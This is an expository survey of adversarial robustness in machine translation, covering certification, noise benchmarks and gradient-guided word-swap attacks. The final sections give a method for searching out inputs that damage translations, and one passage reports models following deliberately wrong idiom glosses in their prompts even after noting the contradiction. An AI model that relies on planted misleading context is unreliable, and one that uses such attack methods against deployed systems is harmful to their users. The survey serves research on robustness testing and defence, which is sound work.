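# Adversarial robustness of machine translation and other sequence-to-sequence models, and whether certified methods can scale to them

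## What does robustness mean when the output is a sentence?

A sequence-to-sequence model maps one sequence to another, possibly of a different length. Machine translation is the standard example, and speech recognition and question answering have the same form. The adversarial robustness of such a model is how well its output holds up when someone alters the input slightly to make it fail. Ordinary typing errors pose a milder version of the same problem and can also make translations worse. Researchers developed most robustness theory for classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A translation system has no such list, so the definitions need some revision before anyone can ask whether a system satisfies them.

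### How a translation model produces a sentence

The classic neural translation system has two parts, an encoder that turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder that writes the translation. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) encoded the whole source sentence as a fixed set of 8,000 numbers, which was all the decoder had to work from. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, removes that restriction. Its encoder produces one vector per source token, and the decoder can draw on all of them at every step through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes anew each time. A change to one source token can therefore influence every token of the output.

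A separate program splits the text into tokens, usually pieces of words, before it reaches the encoder. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted a compression algorithm called byte-pair encoding for this. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new symbol, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, it is trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". The vocabulary has a fixed size; Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together.

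A typo can change how a word is split into subword tokens, so one wrong letter can give the model several unfamiliar tokens. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that a conventional English–French model averaged 1.25 tokens per English word on clean text and 2.71 on text with typos from hitting neighbouring keys.

The decoder writes one token at a time. For a source sentence x and a translation y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the model assigns the probability

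p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is the product, over all positions t, of the probability of token t given the source and the tokens already written. A special end-of-sentence token counts as one of the yₜ, and this lets the model spread its probability over outputs of every length.

Finding the most probable y exactly is infeasible, so systems approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises its choice. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 at the first step and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation of A has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding produces a translation with probability 0.18 and misses the one with 0.36. Beam search would find it. It keeps a fixed number of partial translations, called the beam size, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and discards all but the most probable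 results. Sutskever and colleagues found that a beam size of two already gave most of the benefit. Their English–French system scored 33.0 with a beam size of one, 34.5 with two and 34.8 with twelve, on the BLEU scale explained below.

Either way, the procedure makes discrete choices between tokens. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that changing one token alters the probability distribution of every token after it. If two candidates for the third word are nearly tied, a typo in the input can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the sentence.

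Many current systems are decoder-only language models, with no separate encoder. The model receives an instruction and the source sentence, and continues the text with the translation. The product formula stays the same, with x now part of the context. General-purpose language models compete well at this. In the English–Swedish table of *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranks entries to an annual translation contest by automatic scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro came second and GPT-4.1 fourth. Decoding has also become more elaborate. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues had a language model generate candidates by successive refinement, then had language models compare them in pairs and vote. A proof about that system's output would have to cover the sampling and the voting as well as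 the network.

### Robustness for a classifier

An adversarial example for a classifier is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. For images the usual formal version treats the picture as a vector x of pixel values and allows every x′ within a distance ε of it. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is a norm, for instance ordinary Euclidean length. The set of allowed x′ is a ball around x. The definition leans on a convenient fact about pictures: if ε is small enough, nobody can see the difference between x and x′, so the right label cannot have changed, and any change in the classifier's label is a fault.

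A claim of robustness can rest on empirical tests or on a certificate. Empirical tests attack the model, or feed it noisy inputs, and measure how often it withstands them. They cover only the attacks and noise that somebody tried, and Kumar and Goldstein (2021) note in *Center Smoothing* that stronger attacks have often broken defences supported only by such tests. A certificate is a proof that no input in the allowed set changes the output beyond a stated limit, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Some certificates rely on random sampling and hold only with high probability, which Kumar and Goldstein set at 99%.

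Certificates can undercount the inputs at which a model is robust. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the logic for text classifiers. The set of losses (measures of error) that a model can incur over all altered inputs is too large to compute, so the method computes a larger set that is sure to contain it. If even the highest loss in the larger set corresponds to a correct classification, the model is robust at that input. If not, the model may still be robust, because that loss may not correspond to any real input. Attacks can overcount robust inputs, since an attack may fail only because it is weak. If an attack changes the label on 20 of 100 test inputs and a certificate covers 50, the label is stable on between 50 and 80 of them. Only better attacks or tighter proofs can narrow that range.

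An input's certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation for which the certificate holds. For text classifiers, *CluCERT* (2025) measures this radius in changed tokens. A radius of d means that the label stays the same for every sentence that differs from the original in at most d positions.

### Which altered sentences should count?

Small changes to an image can be invisible, but Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a reader will generally notice even one flipped character in a text. They also observe that sentences have no standard distance comparable to the norm used for images. Anyone who claims that a translation model is robust must therefore first choose a perturbation set P(x), which contains all the altered versions of the input sentence x that the claim covers. Three choices are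 most common, and none is fully satisfactory.

The first is a ball in embedding space, which contains every point within ε of the vectors, or embeddings, that the network assigns to the original tokens. This keeps the mathematics of the image case intact. But most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any token. If ε is small, the ball may contain no sentence other than the original, so the certificate would cover no change that a person could type, and if ε is large, the ball includes unrelated words. Words with nearby embeddings can also differ in meaning. When Michel and colleagues restricted an attack to each word's ten nearest neighbours, it turned the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") into one that opens with "interrogez" ("interrogate").

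Character edits, at least, are changes that people make. They are usually measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Readers cope well with many such edits ("Puorquoi" is still recognisable), though changing one letter can also produce a different word. If only lower-case letters and spaces are allowed, a 100-character sentence has at most 5,327 other strings within one edit, few enough to translate them all and compare the results. For a deterministic decoder, this exhaustive check would be a certificate. Allowing two edits raises the number of strings to well over ten million. Character edits also fit poorly with certificates that count changed tokens, because these compare two sentences position by position and so need the same number of tokens in both. A single typo that splits one token into three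 therefore falls outside a certified radius of any size.

Synonym lists work at the level of words. Jia and colleagues give each word xᵢ a set S(x, i) of permitted substitutes, which includes the word itself, and allow any combination:

P(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

Jia and colleagues drew the substitutes from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep opposites apart, and used a language model to filter out nonsensical replacements. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. If each of 20 words has 10 substitutes, there are 11 options per position, counting the original word, and 11²⁰ sentences, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Translating them all at a thousand per second would take about 21 billion years. For the film reviews in their experiments, they report a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

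The task in those experiments was to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the lists suit that task better than they suit translation. The examples include replacing "films" with "movies" and "best" with "better", and a favourable review stays favourable after either change. A German translator can write "Filme" for either noun, but needs "beste" for "best" and "bessere" for "better". A model that gave the same German sentence whether the review said "best" or "better" would pass the classifier's test of robustness but mistranslate one of the two versions.

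The argument that the right answer cannot have changed, which worked for images, fails for many of the inputs one might put into P(x). Michel and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with "he's very friendly" as an altered version of "he's very adversarial". Only one word differs, but the translation should differ too. They therefore count a perturbation as adversarial only if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the translation. This seems right, but one cannot directly check in a proof that an edit preserves meaning, so in practice whoever defines P(x) has to build that condition in beforehand, through the choice of edits or the quality of the lists.

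### What would a proof establish?

The output is even less constrained, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ different outputs of length L. With the 37,000-token vocabulary used by Vaswani and colleagues and a length of 20, that is about 2 × 10⁹¹. Almost all of these are gibberish, but a typical source sentence has many correct translations, and two competent translators will often write different ones.

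Evaluation therefore relies on scoring how similar the output is to a human-written reference translation. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. It counts only exact matches, so a correct synonym gets no credit. The chrF score compares sequences of characters instead, and combines the share of the output's sequences that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's that appear in the output. Two inflections of the same word therefore get partial credit. COMET is a neural network trained to score translation quality from the source, the output and the reference. All three scores can be misleading, especially on the damaged text that attacks produce.

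The most direct thing to prove about a translation system f, where f includes the tokeniser and the decoding rule, is exact stability:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in P(x).

The output must stay identical, token for token. Ghitu and Wicker use "stability" in this sense, although their threat is an attacker who corrupts the training data and not one who edits the input. For greedy decoding the condition breaks up neatly. Let y = f(x). Leaving ties aside, exact stability holds precisely when, for every x′ in P(x) and every position t,

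p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) > p(v | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) for every other token v.

If the first token is unchanged, the second step starts from the same prefix as before, and so on to the end. The seventh token cannot be certified alone, because its guarantee assumes that the first six are unchanged. Certifying a 20-token output with a 37,000-token vocabulary requires 20 × 36,999 = 739,980 comparisons, each of which must hold for every x′ in P(x). Beam search complicates this because a partial translation discarded for x may be kept for x′ and become the final output.

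Robustness could also be defined without reference to the decoding rule, by requiring only that the model's probabilities change little. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a similar measure, which compares the next-token distributions for x and x′ at each step of a fixed reference output and averages the differences. But small differences in probability do not guarantee the same text. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a shift of 0.002 from the first to the second reverses their order, and greedy decoding then chooses the second token instead.

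Exact stability is also stricter than most users need. If a typo in the source turns "The meeting begins at nine" into "The meeting starts at nine", the property fails although nobody has suffered. The alternative is bounded output change. One chooses a distance d between outputs and a limit δ, and proves that

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ for every x′ in P(x).

Kumar and Goldstein prove a guarantee of this form for outputs in general, where P(x) is a Euclidean ball. If d is zero only for identical outputs, setting δ to zero recovers exact stability.

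The meaning of the guarantee depends on the distance d. If d counts token edits, changing "begins" to "starts" is one edit, and so is deleting "not" from a warning on a medicine label, so no value of δ separates the two cases. A distance that tracked meaning would be better, but the translation scores that might supply one were not designed as distances. Kumar and Goldstein's proof requires d to be symmetric and to satisfy the triangle inequality (the distance from a to c is never more than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c), at least up to a constant factor. The common version of chrF gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra material, so swapping the two sentences changes the score. Adding the scores from both directions, or taking the larger, would fix this. The triangle inequality is harder to satisfy, and COMET's design does not ensure it.

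Neither property implies that the translation is good. A system that outputs the same German sentence for every source sentence is exactly stable over any perturbation set. A certificate for a translation model is therefore meaningful only alongside a measurement of the model's quality on clean text, and researchers have to report both when their proof method increases stability by making the model worse.

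## How much do spelling errors and other noise damage translations?

Every widely used translation system constantly receives text with typing errors and other noise. Researchers test systems with synthetic noise, which follows a rule such as swapping two adjacent letters, and natural noise, which consists of errors and informal spellings that people wrote. In the best-known early experiments, both kinds ruined translations. Noise reduces the quality of later models' translations far less, for reasons that remain unclear.

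### Early systems on misspelled talks

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tested three systems, all trained on clean text, on translating TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. The systems differed mainly in how they represented words. Nematus, a toolkit behind some of the strongest contest entries of its day, used subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. char2char used single characters for both input and output. charCNN kept words as units but computed each word's vector from its letters, using a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the word. One might expect the last two to cope better with a typo, since changing one letter leaves the rest of their input intact.

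Belinkov and Bisk applied four synthetic noises, here with their own example, the word "noise":

- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters in the interior of each word ("nosie").
- Middle random shuffles all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe"). Like swap, it skips words of fewer than four letters.
- Fully random shuffles all the letters of every word ("iones").
- Keyboard typo replaces one letter in each word with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

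For natural noise, they collected corrections that people had made to real texts. The French corrections came from Wikipedia's edit histories, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and the writing of language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. From these they built a table of words and their known misspellings. They replaced every word in the talks that had an entry in the table with one of its misspellings, chosen at random if there were several.

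These are the BLEU scores for German:

| System | Clean | Swap | Keyboard typo | Fully random | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Access to single characters helped against keyboard typos, but a translation that scores 6.40 is no more useful to a reader than one that scores 0.61. Results were similar for the other languages. With natural errors, charCNN fell from 42.54 to 17.42 on French, and Nematus from 29.65 to 11.88 on Czech. Belinkov and Bisk also tested Google Translate, which dropped from 43.3 to 16.7 on French and from 38.7 to 18.6 on German, and a spell-checker recovered only part of the loss.

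The systems also failed in different ways. Belinkov and Bisk gave them a German version of an old internet joke, a scrambled paragraph claiming that people can read scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. A German speaker who had never seen the joke translated it without trouble. Nematus copied most of the garbled words into its output, which at least makes the failure obvious to a reader. The char2char output described Cambridge University as "one of the most important features" of Cambridge University, and charCNN produced text about crude oil and recycling.

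These scores describe much denser noise than almost anyone's writing contains. The keyboard rule damaged every word, and the natural errors replaced 41% of the words in the French test talks, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The German error table covered only 1,344 different words, most useful for short ones; among German words of more than four letters, the share that Belinkov and Bisk could replace fell to 25%. Density is only part of the explanation, because Belinkov and Bisk also plotted German quality against the share of altered words and report that even small amounts of noise caused substantial drops. But the differences in density make the columns of the results table hard to compare. Natural errors lowered scores less than keyboard typos did, but they also altered far fewer words.

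Belinkov and Bisk also examined about 40 of the German natural errors by hand. In 34% of them, the writer spelled the word roughly as it sounds, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"). Another 32% had missing letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience"). The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and extra letters. The sample is small and many of the writers were learners, but none of the four synthetic rules drops a letter or imitates pronunciation, so a system could pass all four tests and still fail on the two most common kinds of error in the sample.

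Belinkov and Bisk also tested a model, meanChar, that is provably robust to any scrambling of letters within words. It represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. An average ignores order, so the rest of the network receives the same input for "noise" and "iones" and must produce the same translation. On French, meanChar scored 34.26 whether or not the words were scrambled, while charCNN scored 42.54 on clean text and 1.71 on fully scrambled text. But the guarantee covers only scrambling, and keyboard typos reduced meanChar's score to 4.27. Averaging also discards differences that matter, since English "form" and "from" would have the same vector. On Czech, meanChar scored 3.73 even on clean text, too low to be useful, while charCNN scored 25.99. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the complexity of Czech word forms may be to blame.

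### What people type on Reddit

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, collected English, French and Japanese comments from Reddit and had professionals translate them, so that systems could be tested on text as people actually write it. Besides misspellings such as "recieve", the difficulties they list are missing words, grammatical slips, spoken forms ("wanna"), slang ("tbh" for "to be honest"), dialect, mixtures of languages ("This is so kawaii"), Reddit jargon ("upvote"), emojis and half-masked swear words.

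Michel and Neubig selected the comments for noisiness. In English, French and Japanese, they kept a comment only if a language model trained on clean text gave at least one of its lines a lower probability than 99% of the clean sentences. English and French comments also had to contain at least one word absent from a large body of clean text. After discarding extreme cases, such as pictures made of punctuation marks, they kept about 1,000 test sentences for each of four directions: English to and from French, and English to and from Japanese.

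Even so, spelling errors were fairly rare. An online checker found 2.18 per 100 tokens in the English test comments, about ten times the rate in a standard set of news articles (0.21), but only about one error for every three sentences. Belinkov and Bisk had replaced words at nearly twenty times the rate of errors in the comments. The checker also found 0.56 grammatical errors per 100 tokens, and searches using word lists found 0.29 emojis and 0.24 profanities. These counts don't include slang or jargon, which a spell-checker may accept and a translation system may still get wrong.

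In 2019 the organisers of WMT, the annual translation contest, set a task on new Reddit comments collected in the same way. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 entries from 11 teams. From French to English, the baseline system scored 25.6 BLEU and the winner, from Naver Labs Europe, scored 47.93. From English to French, the scores were 22.1 and 41.39. Professional translators rated outputs from 1 to 100 and gave the winner averages of 85.3 and 75.5 respectively. Japanese proved harder, with best BLEU scores of 17.73 into Japanese and 16.41 out of it.

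Most of these gains seem to have come from better translation in general rather than from techniques for handling noise. The baseline was an older recurrent network. A team from Prague reported that its Transformer was already more than 10 points better before any adjustment to Reddit text, and that further training on Reddit comments added only about two. Naver's system gained more than five points from cleaning its training data. Methods aimed at social media mattered more to the differences among the top systems. The winner processed capitalisation separately from the words, and was noticeably better at sentences that end in capitals for emphasis. Some teams copied emojis straight into the output, and one reports a gain of up to 1.4 points from this. The winner also did much better on words that appeared rarely or never in the Reddit training comments. For English to Japanese, the translators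 preferred a system that wrote in a more colloquial style, although its BLEU score was slightly lower than the winner's.

The second edition, described in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020), instead tested how well general-purpose systems handle kinds of text that their builders had not prepared for. Teams trained their systems on the data for the ordinary news task, then translated Reddit comments, transcripts of read speech, and comments by Wikipedia editors, without knowing in advance what the texts would be. In a second phase, they received 10,000 sentence pairs from one of these sources.

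This task also introduced a check for "catastrophic" errors. When annotators rated a translation as poor or bad, they also had to report whether it changed the meaning in a way that could have religious, medical, legal or financial consequences, or added abuse absent from the original. The categories include reversed negation, wrong names and wrong numbers. Such an error may involve a single word and barely change the BLEU score. To find source texts likely to provoke these errors, Specia and colleagues translated 17,000 Wikipedia comments with their own system and chose those where something seemed to go wrong, for instance where the translation contained a toxic word and the source did not. These comments are a good stress test, but error rates on them will be higher than on ordinary comments. One team's models scored better on the task's noisy texts than on the usual news articles, and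 the team took this as a sign that varied training data had already made them robust. This is weak evidence, because the two sets differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to noise.

### Later models lose much less

Reddit comments test a system on the whole mixture of noise, but they come without corrected versions, so one cannot tell how much of a bad score is due to misspellings. For this reason, Peters and Martins went back to synthetic noise, this time varying the amount. They took test sentences from FLORES, a public multilingual benchmark, and damaged between 10% and 100% of the words. In each damaged word, they swapped two adjacent letters, dropped a letter, doubled a letter, or replaced a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They translated between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, in both directions.

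They compared four systems. The OPUS models are conventional Transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, and each translates a single language pair in one direction. NLLB is an encoder-decoder model for 202 languages, and they used the version with 3.3 billion parameters. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model whose developers adapted Meta's Llama 2 for translation. The fourth system is OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose size and training data are secret.

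To sum up each system's decline in one number, Peters and Martins defined the COMET-slope. Let D(p) be the change in the COMET score when a proportion p of the words is damaged, so that D(0) = 0. They fitted a straight line through the origin,

D(p) ≈ s · p,

and the slope s is the COMET-slope. A slope of −20 means that the system would lose about 20 points if every word were damaged, and a slope near zero means that noise hardly matters. When scoring, they gave COMET the clean source sentence, so that the score measured how well the translation conveyed what the writer had meant.

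The slopes from English to French were as follows, with the COMET scores on clean text for comparison:

| System | Clean score | Swap | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

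The systems' scores on clean text gave little indication of how much noise would hurt them, since only about one point separated the best from the worst. With a swap in every word, OPUS lost about 71 points and GPT-3.5 lost between four and five. Across all 32 combinations of eight translation directions and four types of noise, OPUS always had the steepest decline, and GPT-3.5 had the mildest in 31.

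The slope summarizes the effect of heavy noise better than that of light noise. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, s is a weighted average of the ratios D(p)/p, with weights proportional to p². With ten evenly spaced doses from 10% to 100%, the three lightest together carry less than 4% of the weight, so s mostly reflects text in which the majority of words are damaged. Applying it to the light noise of real messages assumes that the decline is linear even at low doses.

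GPT-3.5 was also much less robust to errors in Korean than in German, French or English. When it translated into English, its swap slope was −4.36 from German and −5.85 from French, but −20.89 from Korean, close to NLLB's −22.89. GPT-3.5's slope from English into Korean, where the errors are in the English, was −4.79.

Noisy input can produce translations that are fluent but inaccurate. Peters and Martins measured the fluency of translations by the probability that another language model assigned to them. NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English from French as the number of swaps rose, even though NLLB's translation quality fell considerably. Someone who cannot read the source would have little reason to suspect these translations.

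### Why are they more robust?

None of the three open systems used any technique designed to make it robust. Size may help, but being large and multilingual is clearly not enough. OPUS is at least 14 times smaller than each of the other models and the only one limited to a single language pair, so Peters and Martins tested whether size and multilinguality explained the difference in robustness. They ran M2M-1.2B, an earlier multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, and two smaller versions of NLLB on English–French swaps. The NLLB version with 1.3 billion parameters held up about as well as the one with 3.3 billion. M2M-1.2B is also multilingual and almost the same size as the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB, but it did nearly as badly as OPUS. The smallest NLLB, with 600 million parameters, fell in between.

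Tokenisers that split noisy words into more pieces probably do some harm, but the ranking of the three larger systems must have another cause. Keyboard typos more than doubled the OPUS tokeniser's output per English word, and OPUS was also the least robust system. But GPT-3.5's average rose from 1.24 to 2.23 tokens per word, a larger increase than NLLB's (1.40 to 2.20), and GPT-3.5 was far more robust than NLLB. In Korean, Tower cuts text into very small pieces, more than six per word even when the text is clean, so a typo leaves much of the token sequence unchanged. On a scale where 100 means identical sequences, the overlap between clean and fully swapped text was 50.0 for Tower, 39.5 for GPT-3.5, 27.6 for NLLB and 21.6 for OPUS. Yet Tower's swap slope from Korean to English was −26.16, slightly worse than NLLB's. Noise also slows translation, since longer token sequences take longer to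 process.

The training objective may contribute. A conventional translation model learns to predict only the translation, while a language model learns to predict all the text it sees. In *Language Models are Good Translators*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021) compared encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with the same data and about the same number of parameters. When they also trained the decoder-only model to predict the source sentence, it matched the encoder-decoder model's quality, and they report that this extra training made it more robust to missing words. But NLLB, an encoder-decoder model, was about as robust as Tower, so the training objective cannot be the main reason either.

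The remaining possible explanation is the training data. Text from the web contains many typos, and a model trained on enough of it may have learned that "recieve" and "receive" appear in the same contexts. This would fit GPT-3.5's weaker performance on Korean errors, if its training data contained less Korean. But this is a guess. Peters and Martins leave the cause open, and an experiment that varied only the training data would be expensive at this scale. GPT-3.5's scores could also overstate its robustness, because FLORES is public and a model that had seen its sentences and their translations during training might recognise them despite the noise.

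### From damaged benchmarks to real messages

Two further experiments by Peters and Martins suggest that the improvement is real. The first used Reddit comments from the MTNT dataset. From English to French, OPUS scored 77.51 on COMET, NLLB 79.20, Tower 80.65 and GPT-3.5 81.33, the same order as for swaps. The order was also the same from French to English, where scores ranged from 80.07 for OPUS to 84.72 for GPT-3.5.

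The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 from English to French was 3.8 points on these comments, compared with 1.1 on clean FLORES text. Misspellings probably explain only part of the increase. If 2.18% of the words are misspelled and each does as much harm as a swap, the slopes imply a loss of about 1.5 points for OPUS and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. That would account for about half of the increase. The estimate is crude, for the reasons already given, but it suggests that slang, jargon and informal style matter about as much as spelling.

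The second experiment used MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with manually corrected versions. About 7% of the words in the English posts are non-standard, 8% in the Spanish and 9% in the German. The collection has no translations, so a model cannot have memorised them from it. Peters and Martins therefore scored each system's translations of both versions with an automatic quality measure that needs no reference translation. From English to German, using the original post instead of the corrected one lowered the score by 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The order was the same in the other three directions tested, and GPT-3.5's score never fell by more than 1.32 points.

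For GPT-3.5, even that small loss is larger than its tolerance for typos would predict. Its English–German swap slope of −3.89, applied to 7% of the words, implies a loss of about 0.3 points, and the actual loss was about four times that. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but a larger loss is plausible. A scrambled word keeps most of the evidence of the original word, while an abbreviation such as "smh" ("shaking my head") gives very little evidence of its meaning, so the model can interpret it only if it appeared in the training data.

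### Current systems and new kinds of noise

The GPT-3.5 version in these experiments dates from late 2023, and the other systems are about the same age or older. Language models have improved a lot since then, so simple typing errors in English probably do very little damage to the best models' translations. This is an extrapolation from the trend, though, and it is much less certain for languages that are scarce in the training data.

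Even without noise, current models are still uneven at translating less widely used languages. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemma 3 and Google Translate, on 22 language pairs with 3,000 sentences each. Most of the language models did clearly worse on Arabic–Hebrew, English–Tamil and Khmer–English than on pairs of widely used languages. The test sentences were public and the models may have seen them in training, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the weakness.

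Qian and Scherrer relate the failures to the share of a model's vocabulary that a language uses, which they measured by tokenising the sample sentences in each language and counting the distinct tokens. For one small Qwen model, Arabic used 2,469 of 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. The correlation between this share and COMET scores was between 0.47 and 0.72 for every model except one. A low share suggests that the model saw little of the language in training, although it may also reflect how the tokeniser treats the script. The study used ordinary text, but if models learn to tolerate misspellings by seeing many of them, misspelled Tamil or Khmer should cause more trouble than misspelled English. The Korean results for GPT-3.5 are consistent with this.

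Noise can also come from sources other than the user, because some systems built on language models look up background information, such as the meaning of an idiom, and add it to the prompt. In *Exposing the Cracks*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that information is wrong. For example, the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon" literally means "to Kankkula's well" and is used for something that goes down the drain. They gave models the correct meaning, a literal translation, or an opposite meaning such as "to good use", and another language model scored how well the translation conveyed the idiom, from 0 to 3. Over ten language pairs, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.2 with no help, 2.3 with the correct meaning, 1.4 with the literal translation and 0.8 with the opposite meaning. Shuffling the words of the correct meaning lowered the average only slightly, to 2.1. From Hindi to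 English, the opposite meaning reduced the score from 0.8 to 0.3.

Letting a model reason before it answered made its translations worse. With the opposite meaning in the prompt, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.8 when it translated directly and 0.4 when it reasoned first. In some cases the model noted in its reasoning that the supplied meaning contradicted the source, but still used that meaning in its translation. A robustness claim about such a system must also cover the retrieved text, so the perturbation set must include altered versions of the whole prompt.

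## What can an attacker achieve by searching for the worst input?

Tests with random noise show how a translation system handles typical errors but reveal little about the worst one. Suppose five of the 5,327 strings within one edit of a 100-character sentence make a system drop the word "not". A tester who tries 100 of the strings at random will miss all five about 91% of the time, and finding one will barely change the average score. An attacker needs only one of the five and can search for it instead of sampling at random.

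Some errors also do far more harm than others. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic phrase for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken one word for another that differs by a single character. The error was accidental, but an attacker could search for others like it.

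The search is easiest for a white-box attacker, who has a copy of the model and can read its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit text and read the translations.

### Choosing a word with the gradient

The standard white-box method replaces words one at a time and uses calculus to guess which replacement will do the most damage. Michel and colleagues give a clear version. Let x be the source sentence, y its correct translation and x′ an altered source. The attacker tries to maximise the loss

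L(x′) = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Each term grows as the model becomes less likely to produce the correct next token, given the correct earlier tokens.

With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 800,000 possible single-word swaps, and running the model on each would be slow. But the model reads word i as a vector wᵢ, and L is a smooth function of that vector. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient gᵢ at every position, which is the list of rates at which L rises as each coordinate of wᵢ increases. If v is the vector of a candidate replacement, then to a first approximation

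L(x with v in place of wᵢ) ≈ L(x) + (v − wᵢ) · gᵢ.

L(x) is the same for every candidate, so the attacker picks the position i and the word v that maximise (v − wᵢ) · gᵢ, the dot product of the change in word vector and the gradient. A single matrix multiplication scores all 800,000 swaps.

For example, with two-dimensional vectors wᵢ = (1, 1) and gᵢ = (2, −1), a replacement at (2, 1) differs from the old vector by (1, 0) and scores 2. One at (1, 3) scores −2, so it should lower the model's loss. One at (4, 0) scores highest, at 7, but it is also the furthest from the original word, and a linear approximation gets less accurate with distance. The score is therefore better for ranking candidates than for predicting the damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 between estimated and actual increases in loss on German sentences. A common remedy is to shortlist the highest-scoring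 candidates and run the model on them.

Finding the best combination of several swaps is much harder. For three swaps in the same 20-word sentence, there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. Each swap changes the gradients at the other positions, so adding up the approximate effects of individual swaps may not identify the best three. Attackers therefore usually search greedily, making the best single swap, recomputing the gradients, and repeating. This can miss a pair of swaps that do harm only together. Beam search over partly altered sentences misses fewer such pairs but takes more computation.

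An attacker who edits a subword model's tokens still has to submit text, which the model's tokeniser may split differently. For example, the tokens "l", "ow" and "er" form the text "lower", but the tokeniser may split that word into "low" and "er", giving the model an input the attacker didn't test. Michel and colleagues therefore turn each altered sentence back into text and tokenise it again. Typos that split one token into several cause a different problem, because the formula above can only compare one vector with another at a fixed position.

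### Making the translation worse

The simplest goal, called an untargeted attack, is to lower translation quality in any way. Michel and colleagues trained recurrent networks and Transformers, with word and subword vocabularies, to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Three unrestricted replacements per sentence lowered the chrF score by 24% to 27% in all twelve combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. When they allowed only each word's ten nearest neighbours as replacements, the score fell by 15% to 21%.

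If a model is fragile enough, searching for the worst edit does little more damage than editing at random. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked models that read the source character by character, similar to the charCNN in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, and edited every word once. The French–English model scored above 37 BLEU on clean text. When they replaced one letter per word, it scored 4.27 with letters chosen by gradient and 6.98 with letters chosen at random. For swaps of adjacent letters in German, the random edits did slightly more damage than the chosen ones (4.74 BLEU against 4.94).

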